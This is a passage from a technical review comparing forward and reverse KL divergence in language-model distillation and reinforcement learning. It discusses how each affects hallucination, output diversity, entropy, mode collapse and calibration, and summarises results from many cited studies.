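The argument so far is about improbable text, so it explains hallucination only if the things a demonstrator rarely writes are false, which is often not the case. A leaked token can be a misspelling, or a correct but unusual word such as "azure" for the colour of the sky. A false dissertation title, however, consists of ordinary words in a likely order. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes text sampled from a model's low-probability tail as incoherent, which is different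 from being false.

A teacher's probabilities are also a poor guide to truth when the teacher is unsure. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, grouped tokens by the entropy of the teacher's prediction. As entropy rose, the teacher's top choice matched the real next token less often in every type of text they examined, and on factual questions the teacher gave the correct answer less probability. The correct answer may then be in the tail with the wrong ones, and a loss that removes the tail would remove it too.

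The premise holds best when the teacher knows a fact and almost always states it correctly. If the teacher gives the right date 99.9 per cent of the time, nearly any other date the student produces will be false.

### MiniLLM and the case for reverse KL

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) turned the leakage argument into a widely used case for reverse KL. It argued that forward KL suits classification, which has few possible outputs, but not open-ended writing, where the teacher's distribution has more modes than a small student can represent. Reverse KL would let the student skip the rarer modes and concentrate on being correct. By 2026, as He and colleagues note, reverse KL was the standard direction for on-policy distillation.

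The student first learns from human-written answers. It then writes its own responses and learns from them by policy gradients, with each token's score equal to the sum of log(p/q) over that token and all later ones. On its own, this procedure taught small students to write repeated phrases and short or meaningless strings that had a high probability under the teacher. Gu and colleagues made three changes to prevent this:

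- They computed the part of the gradient for the current token exactly, by summing over the vocabulary.
- They drew each training token from a mixture of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student.
- They averaged the score for later tokens over the remaining length, which removed an incentive to stop early.

Training also kept the standard next-token loss on ordinary text. Without the length correction, the smallest student's Rouge-L score on the main test set fell from 24.6 to 14.7, and without the teacher mixture it fell to 20.4. The teacher can assign high probability to meaningless strings.

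The students had between 120 million and 7 billion parameters, and their teachers had between 1.5 and 13 billion. The table shows the average Rouge-L across the five test sets for three of the seven students.

| Student | SFT on human answers | Forward KL to the teacher | SFT on teacher answers | MiniLLM | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million | 16.6 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 23.5 |
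| OPT, 1.3 billion | 20.9 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Human raters also preferred the 7-billion-parameter MiniLLM student to the three alternatives and rated it about as highly as its teacher. The methods scored similarly when the reference answer had five tokens or fewer, but MiniLLM scored higher on longer answers. A measure of accumulated error kept rising with length for the other methods but levelled off for MiniLLM after about 150 tokens.

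None of these results measures how often the models make false statements, even though truthfulness is part of the case for the method. They also do not isolate the effect of the divergence, because MiniLLM trains on the student's own text while the alternatives use fixed text. Wu and colleagues found almost identical Rouge-L scores for forward and reverse KL with a GPT-2 student of the same size. Much of MiniLLM's advantage may therefore come from on-policy training, which would also explain why MiniLLM's errors stop accumulating.

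### Limiting the loss or cutting off the tail

An earlier method, loss truncation, tries to limit the penalty for missing mass by ignoring the training examples with the highest loss. In the choice above between an incomplete student and a rambling one, it would discard the rare responses that the incomplete student misses, so training would favor the incomplete student. However, truncation can also discard true but obscure facts, because their loss can be as high as that of mistakes in the data.

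Training with total variation (TV) keeps every example but caps the penalty at 0.5 per unit of missing probability. Gu and colleagues list TV among earlier remedies, along with optimal transport, which accounts for the distance between outcomes.

Developers can also remove the tail after training with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Ji and colleagues point out that truncated sampling keeps the reverse KL from the original model finite, because it never produces anything the model could not. They argue that developers should train the model to capture everything in the data and then select the good part during sampling.

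This weakens the case against forward KL. If the leaked tokens are all in the tail, truncation removes them and the 39 per cent chance of an odd token falls to zero, with no change to the training loss. Results from Zucchet and Linderman support the same conclusion. In their distillation runs, forward KL lowered a student's accuracy on mathematics problems and reverse KL raised it slightly, but they suggest the drop may be largely due to the student's higher entropy rather than what it learned.

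Truncation does not help when false statements are among the most probable outputs. A student that assigns equal probability to four dissertation titles, one of them correct, will still output a wrong one three times in four.

It also gives some human text zero probability, so the forward KL from human text becomes infinite. Ji and colleagues propose reweighting whole responses until measures such as repetition and coherence match their average values in human text, while keeping the reverse KL from the original model as small as possible. They prove that this lowers the cross-entropy on human text by exactly that reverse KL. Samples can therefore improve without losing coverage, although truth was not among the measures they used.

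### Why a good fit still produces errors

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that false statements would arise even if the training data contained none. The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Take an equal mixture of true statements from the demonstrator and random false ones. Label a statement true if the student's probability for it is above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. If m is the share of wrong labels and T is the number of true statements, then

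student's error rate ≥ 2m − T/F − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the student and the demonstrator give to statements above the threshold. The proof has three steps:

1. Each false statement above the threshold has a student probability of more than 1/F. The fraction of false statements labelled true is therefore at most the student's probability of producing one of them.
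2. The fraction of true statements labelled false is the demonstrator's total probability below the threshold. This is at most δ more than the student's total there, which covers false statements and true ones. The true ones contribute at most T/F, because each has a probability of at most 1/F.
3. The two fractions add up to 2m. Their sum is therefore at most the student's total probability of a false statement, plus T/F and δ.

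The difference δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which forward KL tends to remove. One way to adjust the student is to multiply every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At a factor of 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor has size δ. Whenever δ is above zero, a student flexible enough to make this adjustment can lower its loss. A student trained with forward KL will therefore make errors if true and false statements are hard to tell apart.

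By the same calculation, the adjustment under reverse KL instead stops helping when the average of log(q/p) over the student's outputs is the same above and below the threshold, which can happen while δ is large. A reverse KL student can thus avoid the errors by dropping some of the true statements. An extreme case is a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it fits the demonstrator badly. Any objective that preserves the demonstrator's breadth keeps δ small, so the bound applies to it whichever divergence it uses.

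For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, OpenAI estimates the minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20 per cent, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. With 100 million examples, the exact theorem gives a minimum of 18 per cent.

Models can also make errors because they are too weak to distinguish contexts that need different answers. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot tell whether "completely out of" began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If each beginning is equally common, the model chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. For questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, the bound contains no calibration term. A student that splits its probability evenly has the same error rate as one that always writes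 "her mind", so changing the divergence does not reduce these errors.

Later training may not remove these errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks OpenAI examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

### The trade-off between breadth and validity

A separate line of theory studies whether a learner can be both valid and broad, without assuming any particular loss. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a learner that sees examples from an unknown language on a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. At each step the learner must output a new string, and from some point on every output must belong to the language. They proved that this is possible for any countable list. Their method gradually narrows its range of outputs, which they compare to mode collapse, where a model produces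 only a small part of what it should.

For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all except one. If 7,341 has not appeared after a million examples, it might be the exception or it might be rare. A learner willing to output every unseen number will include the exception if there is one, while a learner that holds back doubtful numbers will miss valid ones if there is no exception. The second learner can still become reliable by naming only numbers above a steadily rising limit, which will eventually pass any exception.

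In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most collections of candidate languages, no learner in a broad class can both avoid all invalid strings and cover every unseen valid one, even with unlimited examples. This class includes next-token predictors.

The result depends on a strict definition of breadth. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures the share of the language that the learner outputs over time, and gives a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), later work raised this share to one half. No method can guarantee more, because the examples may take up the other half and the learner is not allowed to repeat them. A model can therefore avoid errors without limiting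 itself to a handful of safe answers.

Allowing errors does not always increase breadth either. Panigrahi and colleagues construct an uncountable collection of languages for which a learner can avoid errors in the long run but can guarantee covering only a zero share of the language, and this guarantee stays at zero whatever rate of hallucination is allowed.

These theorems do not favour either direction of KL. A plain softmax gives every string some probability, so it fails the strict test of validity whichever divergence was used in training. The information available to the learner matters more. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and full breadth are both possible for any countable collection if the learner also receives examples labelled as invalid, which a file of good demonstrations does not contain. On-policy distillation provides something similar, because the student writes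 a string and the teacher's probabilities can mark it as unlikely. This advantage comes from using the student's text with a teacher whose probabilities are available, and it depends on how well those probabilities distinguish true strings from false ones.

### Reducing hallucination without leaving forward KL

In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to the targets used in SFT rather than the direction of KL. SFT treats one token as correct and every alternative as wrong, which they argue makes a model overconfident. They added soft-label distillation from a larger teacher, which is still a form of forward KL, and tested whether the students' summaries were faithful to the source article.

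At the heaviest teacher weighting for each model, an automatic measure of factual consistency on XSum, a set of BBC articles, rose from 73.8 to 76.2 per cent for Llama 2, from 79.2 to 80.9 for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0 to 77.6 for Qwen 2.5. A second measure, which uses the model's attention to detect unsupported passages, rose by 2.0 points for Qwen but fell by 1.5 for Llama 2. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The results are modest evidence that richer targets can reduce unfaithful output without a change of divergence.

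Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a larger effect on questions a model could answer before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy held steady when they left out the unknown facts.

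A forward KL penalty shrank the decline to about 2 points by keeping the model close to a copy saved before it had seen any unknown facts. The model still learned almost as many new facts. During fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, the penalty reduced the decline from 7.4 points to 1.7.

The cause seems to be interference between similar facts. Training on invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget facts about real places. Using random identifiers instead caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If SFT had merely taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, as Gao's argument would suggest, both kinds of name should have caused similar forgetting.

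### Experiments that change only the divergence

Few experiments measure factual accuracy while changing only the divergence. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) has the clearest results. It represents facts as tables that map pairs of digits to random digits, so a model can answer only by memorising the entries. The student learned 20 tables, and a teacher with the same architecture learned five more. The student then trained on its own text with the teacher's probabilities as targets.

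*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two directions on new facts, taken from recent news. In its self-distillation setup, the teacher's prompt included the correct answer, and both teacher and student predicted the tokens of that answer. A study by He and colleagues tested recall of general knowledge after distilling an instruction-tuned teacher with 7 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion, weighting the distillation loss and the ordinary next-token loss equally.

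| Experiment | Forward KL: correct | Reverse KL: correct |
|---|---|---|
| New digit tables, Qwen3-4B (Tang and Yang) | 54.1% | 10.95% |
| New digit tables, Gemma-2-2B (Tang and Yang) | 94.1% | 32.95% |
| Recent news (Zhu and colleagues) | 38.0% | 11.0% |
| TriviaQA (He and colleagues) | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions (He and colleagues) | 24.7% | 24.1% |
| SimpleQA (He and colleagues) | 8.4% | 8.4% |

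The large gaps all occur on facts that were new to the student. Tang and Yang attribute them to how little reverse KL penalises a student that almost never gives the right answer. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause because teacher and student had the same architecture. The source of the text made little difference, since the Qwen student scored 54.05 per cent with forward KL on the teacher's text. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) scored 9.1 per cent, no better than reverse KL.

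On questions that needed several lookups, the Qwen student trained with reverse KL followed the required format perfectly but filled in false values, such as 0135 where the table gave 8135. The reverse KL students did not produce the garbled text described in the leakage argument. Sampling more answers did not help much. Across four models, reverse KL students answered 13.1 per cent of single-lookup questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step, and got at least one of 32 sampled answers right on 15.7 per cent.

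However, these experiments do not settle the leakage argument. Tang and Yang, like Zhu and colleagues, scored the students' most likely tokens, which excludes the tail where leakage would appear. They also measured recall, which does not distinguish false answers from abstentions. A direct test would sample from students that differ only in the divergence used to train them, and count false statements and abstentions separately.

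The choice between distillation and ordinary next-token training affected general knowledge more than the direction of KL did. In He and colleagues' experiments, the student scored 56.7 per cent on TriviaQA with next-token training alone, higher than either distilled version. Before distillation began, the student had learned most of the facts the teacher was confident about. For the hardest remaining facts, both KL losses pushed the student towards the correct token only about half as strongly as next-token training did.

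Reverse KL did better on reasoning. In the same experiment, the student solved 62.1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with reverse KL and 57.8 per cent with forward KL. Zhao and colleagues also found that reverse KL gave higher average accuracy in mathematics. When Tang and Yang tested whether the Qwen student could combine facts it already knew in new ways, it scored about the same with both, at 76.8 per cent with reverse KL and 76.4 per cent with forward KL.

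*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL because a student with 546 million parameters reached a lower cross-entropy on real text when trained with forward KL (2.42) than with reverse KL (2.70). Cross-entropy is closely tied to what forward KL minimises, so this comparison is biased towards forward KL and is weak evidence of which student makes more false statements.

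## Diversity of output

In distillation, forward KL usually keeps output varied because it heavily penalises a student for dropping any of the demonstrator's answers. Reverse KL usually narrows output, although it can increase variety when the task is too hard for the student. These effects are much less reliable when developers use a divergence as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

### Tokens, responses and solved problems

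Token entropy, the usual proxy for diversity, is the entropy of the student's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a text. Summing the per-position entropies over each response, then averaging the sums over responses sampled from the student, gives the entropy of the student's distribution over whole responses.

Neither figure measures how many different ideas the student has. Suppose a student picks one of four proofs with equal probability in its first word, and always words each proof the same way. Its total entropy is log 4 = 1.39, or 0.003 per token for a proof of 500 tokens. A student that knows only one proof but words it freely could have a hundred times that entropy. To measure variety among whole responses, a researcher has to compare them, for example by counting the methods they use or the words they share.

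Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one student solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. The second student has the better pass@1, at 50 per cent compared with 30 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, the first student's score rises to 99.7 per cent, while the second's stays at 50 per cent. *One Symptom, Three Levers* recommends tracking pass@k because an average score can hide a loss of diversity.

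Pass@k measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, not the variety of its methods, so a student that always writes the same correct proof for each problem scores 100 per cent. Random guessing also scores well, with a pass@16 of 99 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student fully trained with forward KL has a higher average token entropy than its teacher, and that the excess equals the divergence remaining between them.

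Write z(y) for the score that the student gives token y before the softmax. Then log q(y) = z(y) − log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores. Now multiply every score by 1 + ε, which sharpens the student's predictions if ε is positive and flattens them if it is negative. A language model can make this change by rescaling its final layer. At ε = 0, the forward KL in one context changes at a rate of

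(average of z over the student's distribution) − (average of z over the teacher's distribution)

At a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters alters the loss to first order, this difference must average to zero over all contexts. Replacing z with log q leaves it unchanged, because log Z is the same for every token in a context. Averaged over contexts, therefore,

Σ q log q = Σ p log q

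The left side is the student's entropy with a minus sign. The right side is the cross-entropy with a minus sign, and the cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. So, on average,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(p‖q)

In the earlier example, the student splits evenly between "blue" and "grey" because it cannot tell two contexts apart. The teacher's entropy is zero, and the student's entropy and the remaining forward KL are both log 2.

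The identity holds for any fixed source of text, however far the student is from the teacher. But it applies only to the average, so the student can still be more concentrated than the teacher in a particular context, unless the network can rescale its scores there without affecting other contexts.

The same argument gives a weaker result for reverse KL. It limits how much the student's log-probabilities can vary from token to token, but it does not determine whether the student's entropy is above or below the teacher's.

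### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

To study reverse KL, Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model of next-token prediction. They considered the usual example of one bell curve fitted to two peaks a poor guide, because it is continuous and involves no neural network. In the toy model, each context is a fixed list of 128 random numbers, which the student turns into scores for 64 tokens using a single layer of weights. The teacher has a separate random distribution over these tokens for each context. The student uses the same weights for every context, so it can match the teacher in a few hundred contexts but not in thousands.

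With few contexts, students trained with either direction of KL had entropy close to the teacher's. As the number of contexts grew, entropy rose above the teacher's in forward KL students and fell below it in reverse KL students. With many more contexts, or with a teacher that spread its probability over many tokens, entropy rose above the teacher's in reverse KL students too. These results are averages over five random seeds.

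A smaller example shows how both outcomes can occur. Suppose a student cannot tell two equally common contexts apart, so it has to use one distribution for both. By the averaging rule, its optimum is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions under forward KL and their normalised geometric mean under reverse KL. The table gives the entropies for three teachers whose possible outputs are "blue", "grey" and "pale".

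| Teacher's probabilities in the two contexts | Teacher's entropy | Forward KL student | Reverse KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.001, 0.549) and (0.001, 0.45, 0.549) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The first teacher gives almost no probability to "grey" in one context and to "blue" in the other. Reverse KL makes the student avoid both words, so it outputs "pale" 93 per cent of the time. The second teacher has no word that suits both contexts, so the student splits its probability evenly. The third teacher gives no word a probability near zero, and the two means are almost equal.

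Zucchet and Linderman explain the change through the two parts of reverse KL. If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the part that rewards likely text hardly distinguishes between tokens, so the part that rewards entropy dominates. They show that all the smooth f-divergences then have nearly the same optimum, and that the student's excess entropy is approximately

(1 − h/n) × (log V − teacher's entropy)

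where h is the length of the list that represents a context, n is the number of contexts, and V is the number of tokens. In their default setting, h is 128 and n is 2,048. The student's entropy would therefore cover 94 per cent of the distance between the teacher's entropy and the maximum, whichever direction of KL the developer chose.

This rise may rarely matter in practice. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy in their experiments with real language models, though they expect it to do so in some contexts.

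### Why fine-tuning can still narrow a model

The identity implies that a fully trained model's entropy equals its cross-entropy loss on its training data. Both can be computed from the model's own probabilities and the text, so the identity can be tested on ordinary models even though nobody knows the entropy of the "teacher" behind internet text. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two quantities matched closely after pretraining and after SFT, each time on the data the model had last been trained on. They also matched at the end of pretraining for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models had lower losses and therefore lower entropy.

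After SFT, the match no longer held on the pretraining data. This is expected, because the fine-tuned model is no longer at a stationary point for that data.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to put too much probability on text outside the data rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. The identity shows that the models are too spread out on average, but the extra spread could also come from dividing probability too evenly among plausible tokens.

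SFT lowered the OLMo models' entropy even though it minimises forward KL. This can happen because forward KL raises a model's entropy relative to the demonstrator's, not relative to its own starting point. Suppose a model's entropy on some prompts is 1.0 and the demonstrator's is 0.2. If training ends with a forward KL of 0.1, the model's entropy will be 0.3, which is higher than the demonstrator's but much lower than before training. Zucchet and Linderman attribute the fall in OLMo to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data, which is common in data meant to make models helpful and safe.

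A dataset with only one answer per prompt can reduce a model's diversity further. If the student memorises those answers, its loss on them approaches zero, and by the identity its entropy does too, even if the demonstrator would have given varied answers.

### The divergence or the source of the text?

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with text that the student writes, so either could cause a loss of variety. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which treats these as separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL and generalised JS in on-policy training, and measured variety by the word overlap between a student's responses. The responses became more alike as the divergence moved towards reverse KL. Quality often improved at the same time, especially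 when sampling was more random, and the best divergence depended on the task.

Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a base model with 0.6 billion. For each teacher, they trained four students on mathematics problems, one for every combination of KL direction and text source. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both text sources.

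Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the KL direction had two to three times as large an effect. Reverse KL therefore causes the narrowing in standard on-policy distillation, and on-policy sampling slightly counteracts it. Zhao and colleagues also found that the source of the text affected entropy much less than the KL direction did.

The teacher's size made little difference. All three teachers had almost the same entropy, probably because Alibaba distilled them from the same larger models.

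Each of the twelve runs used a single seed. Training lasted less than one pass over the data, so the students had probably not converged. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the change but does not test the exact identity. The entropy measure also gives long responses more weight, and Zucchet and Linderman warn that an average over responses can move in the opposite direction.

The students had similar ability despite the difference in entropy. When sampling was less random, all twelve solved between 43.0 and 46.3 per cent of the test problems, compared with 42.9 per cent for the base model.

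### Self-distillation and entropy collapse

The entropy collapse described earlier, in self-distillation with reverse KL on chemistry questions, came from single-seed runs. But Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern on school mathematics with three seeds. The reverse KL student became less accurate than the original model at a learning rate of 0.00001, while students trained with divergences closer to forward KL kept improving at three times that rate.

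The mathematics experiment ran for 500 steps, with one seed per divergence. Entropy levelled off in every run, but only the forward KL student finished with more entropy than it had at the start. In the chemistry runs, accuracy varied by only a few percentage points unless entropy collapsed, so the choice of divergence affected accuracy mainly by determining whether entropy collapsed.

Many implementations shorten the calculation by comparing the two models only on the student's most likely tokens. How they treat the other tokens can affect diversity. When Zucchet and Linderman grouped all the other tokens into one category, entropy rose as they reduced the number of likely tokens compared. When they ignored the other tokens and rescaled the probabilities of the likely ones, entropy hardly changed.

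This may be why early self-distillation methods moved away from reverse KL. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the first paper on on-policy self-distillation found that forward KL gave the largest gains. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 36.7 per cent to a peak of 43.9 per cent during training, and ended at 41.1 per cent. The review also notes that on a test of 30 problems, scores from two random seeds can differ by up to 15 points. Another well-known method was reported to use reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman found that its code used forward KL.

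### Divergences as penalties beside a reward

Reinforcement learning often includes the KL penalty mentioned earlier, which keeps the model close to its starting point, called the reference model. With q as the model in training and p as the reference, the objective is to maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For mathematics and code, the reward is often 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Such training reliably raises pass@1, but pass@k often stalls or falls below the reference model's.

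Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, name the usual reverse KL penalty as a primary cause of lost diversity. After training with reverse KL or no penalty, their models could still solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before. They replaced the penalty with forward KL or JS and tested this on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both pass@1 and pass@k improved over GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the models lost less of their ability on other tasks. A model trained with forward KL also solved problems in several styles, while one trained with reverse KL used only one.

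Li and colleagues' method changes more than the divergence. Before training, it samples several answers to each problem from the reference model to find the problems that model almost always solves. The model then trains on those problems with the divergence alone, using the reference model's correct answers, and on the harder problems with the reward alone. The forward KL version is therefore close to SFT on the model's own earlier successes. Li and colleagues describe this as rehearsal, and it could preserve old skills partly because of the data it repeats.

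### How a penalty changes the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual intuitions about KL do not carry over to KL penalties in reinforcement learning. In distillation, the target is the teacher's distribution, whichever direction of KL is used. With a penalty, the target depends on both the reward and the penalty, so changing the direction changes the target.

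With a reverse KL penalty, the best possible model is

target(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward for response y, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to this target. Z cancels when two responses are compared, so

target(a)/target(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers in a ratio of 9 to 1. If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1, however strong or weak the penalty is.

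If one answer earns 1 point more than the other and β is 0.1, the exponential multiplies the better answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even if that answer started at odds of 1 to 9, it ends at about 2,400 to 1 and takes almost all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues note that β can be as low as 0.001, where a reward difference of 0.01 has the same effect.

A forward KL penalty leads to a different formula:

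target(y) = β × p(y) / (c − R(y))

where c is again set so that the probabilities sum to one. This also preserves the 9 to 1 ratio when the rewards are equal. When they differ, it suppresses the worse answer much more slowly. The table shows what happens if the rarer answer earns 1 point less than the common one.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Rarer answer under reverse KL | Rarer answer under forward KL |
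|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Both targets concentrate on one answer as the penalty weakens, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion that neither direction of KL guarantees variety. The direction still makes a large difference when the penalty is moderate. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection applies only partly to Li and colleagues' method, which uses the reward and the divergence on separate problems. No reward changes the target on the mastered problems, so forward KL works there as it does in SFT.

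GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method gives rare good answers a bonus that offsets the higher probability the reference model assigns to common ones. In the 90 to 10 example with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22 for the rarer answer would make the two equally likely. They report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules, and that it worked with either direction of KL.

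### Can any penalty prevent collapse?

Two other papers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal model under a reverse KL penalty gives every response some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. The first paper's proof is correct, but it guarantees little diversity in practice because the probability can be tiny. In the example above, the rarer answer has a probability of 0.0005 per cent, so a user would have to sample about 200,000 answers to expect to see it once.

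Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend the negative result to JS in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They group responses into strategies, sets of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the second best is large enough relative to β, the optimal model gives the best strategy nearly all the probability, whether the penalty is KL or JS.

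With two strategies and a reverse KL penalty, a better strategy that starts with 10 per cent of the probability reaches 99 per cent once its average reward exceeds the other's by 6.8 times β. A strategy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has an average reward 0.3 higher than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. This gap is below the threshold when β is 0.1 but far above it when β is 0.001. If both strategies always succeed, the gap is zero and the theorem does not apply.

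In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy eventually dropped suddenly under five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and with a JS penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies. To prevent this, they prompt the model with several solution methods for each problem during training and stop any one method from growing much faster than the rest.

### When the model cannot represent the target

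With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal target for a reverse KL penalty cannot explain a fall in pass@k. If the reference model solves a problem with probability s, the target solves it with probability

s × e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s × e^(1/β))

which is never lower than s. A model that reached its target on every problem would therefore have at least as high a pass@k as before. Any decline must come from a failure to reach the target or from problems outside the training set.

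*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) focuses on misspecification, where a model cannot represent its training target. As the penalty for departing from the reference model weakens (β approaches zero), the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which preserves all the variety among correct answers. A language model may be unable to represent this target, but it can easily memorise one correct answer. With a weak penalty, correctness matters far more than closeness to the reference, so training favours the memorised answer.

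Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens are the same, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The student predicts the last token from the middle one alone, without access to the first. The earlier student wrote "New Angeles" because it had the same limitation.

| Student | Entropy | What it writes |
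|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.52 | About 19 different sequences |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 1.10 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 in 99.6% of cases |

The reference model's entropy is about 3.1 and the filtered distribution's is about 2.0. A student fitted to the filtered distribution by forward KL still produces all nine correct sequences, but only 39 per cent of its output is correct, compared with 35 per cent for the reference model. The choice of divergence determines whether the limited student sacrifices variety or correctness.

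Misspecification accounts for only part of the collapse. A student in this class that is always correct can write at most three different sequences, for instance by always repeating the previous token. The best such student scores higher on the penalised objective than one that writes only 000, because it is closer to the reference model. The narrowing from three sequences to one must therefore come from the optimiser getting stuck. Dymetman found a similar problem even with a student that could represent the filtered distribution, and starting training from a solution found with a stronger penalty greatly reduced it.

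### A case where reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that reverse KL can give a higher pass@k than forward KL. The usual penalty counts only each token's own departure from the reference model, while their method also counts the later departures that token leads to. They compared the two directions on a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows pass@16 for the runs that used the same type of estimate for both directions and no further adjustment.

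| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. More variety helps pass@k only if some of the additional answers are correct. The advantage of reverse KL also depended on details of the method. When they subtracted an estimate of the average penalty, reverse KL scored 68.3 per cent on MATH500, compared with 75.2 per cent for forward KL, though it did better on the 2025 AIME problems.

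Li and colleagues computed forward KL on answers that the reference model had written, while Yao and colleagues estimated it from answers that the model in training had written. A penalty estimated from the trained model's own outputs does little to restore an answer that the model has nearly stopped giving, as in Che and colleagues' analysis of abstention.

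## Calibration and overconfidence

Students trained with reverse KL usually produce a narrower range of outputs, so they put more probability on the ones they do produce. Whether this makes them overconfident depends on how often they are right and on how confidence is measured.

### Three kinds of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer:

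- **Token probability:** multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.
- **Agreement:** sample several responses and find the share that reach the same final answer.
- **Stated confidence:** ask the model to write a number, such as "Confidence: 0.85".

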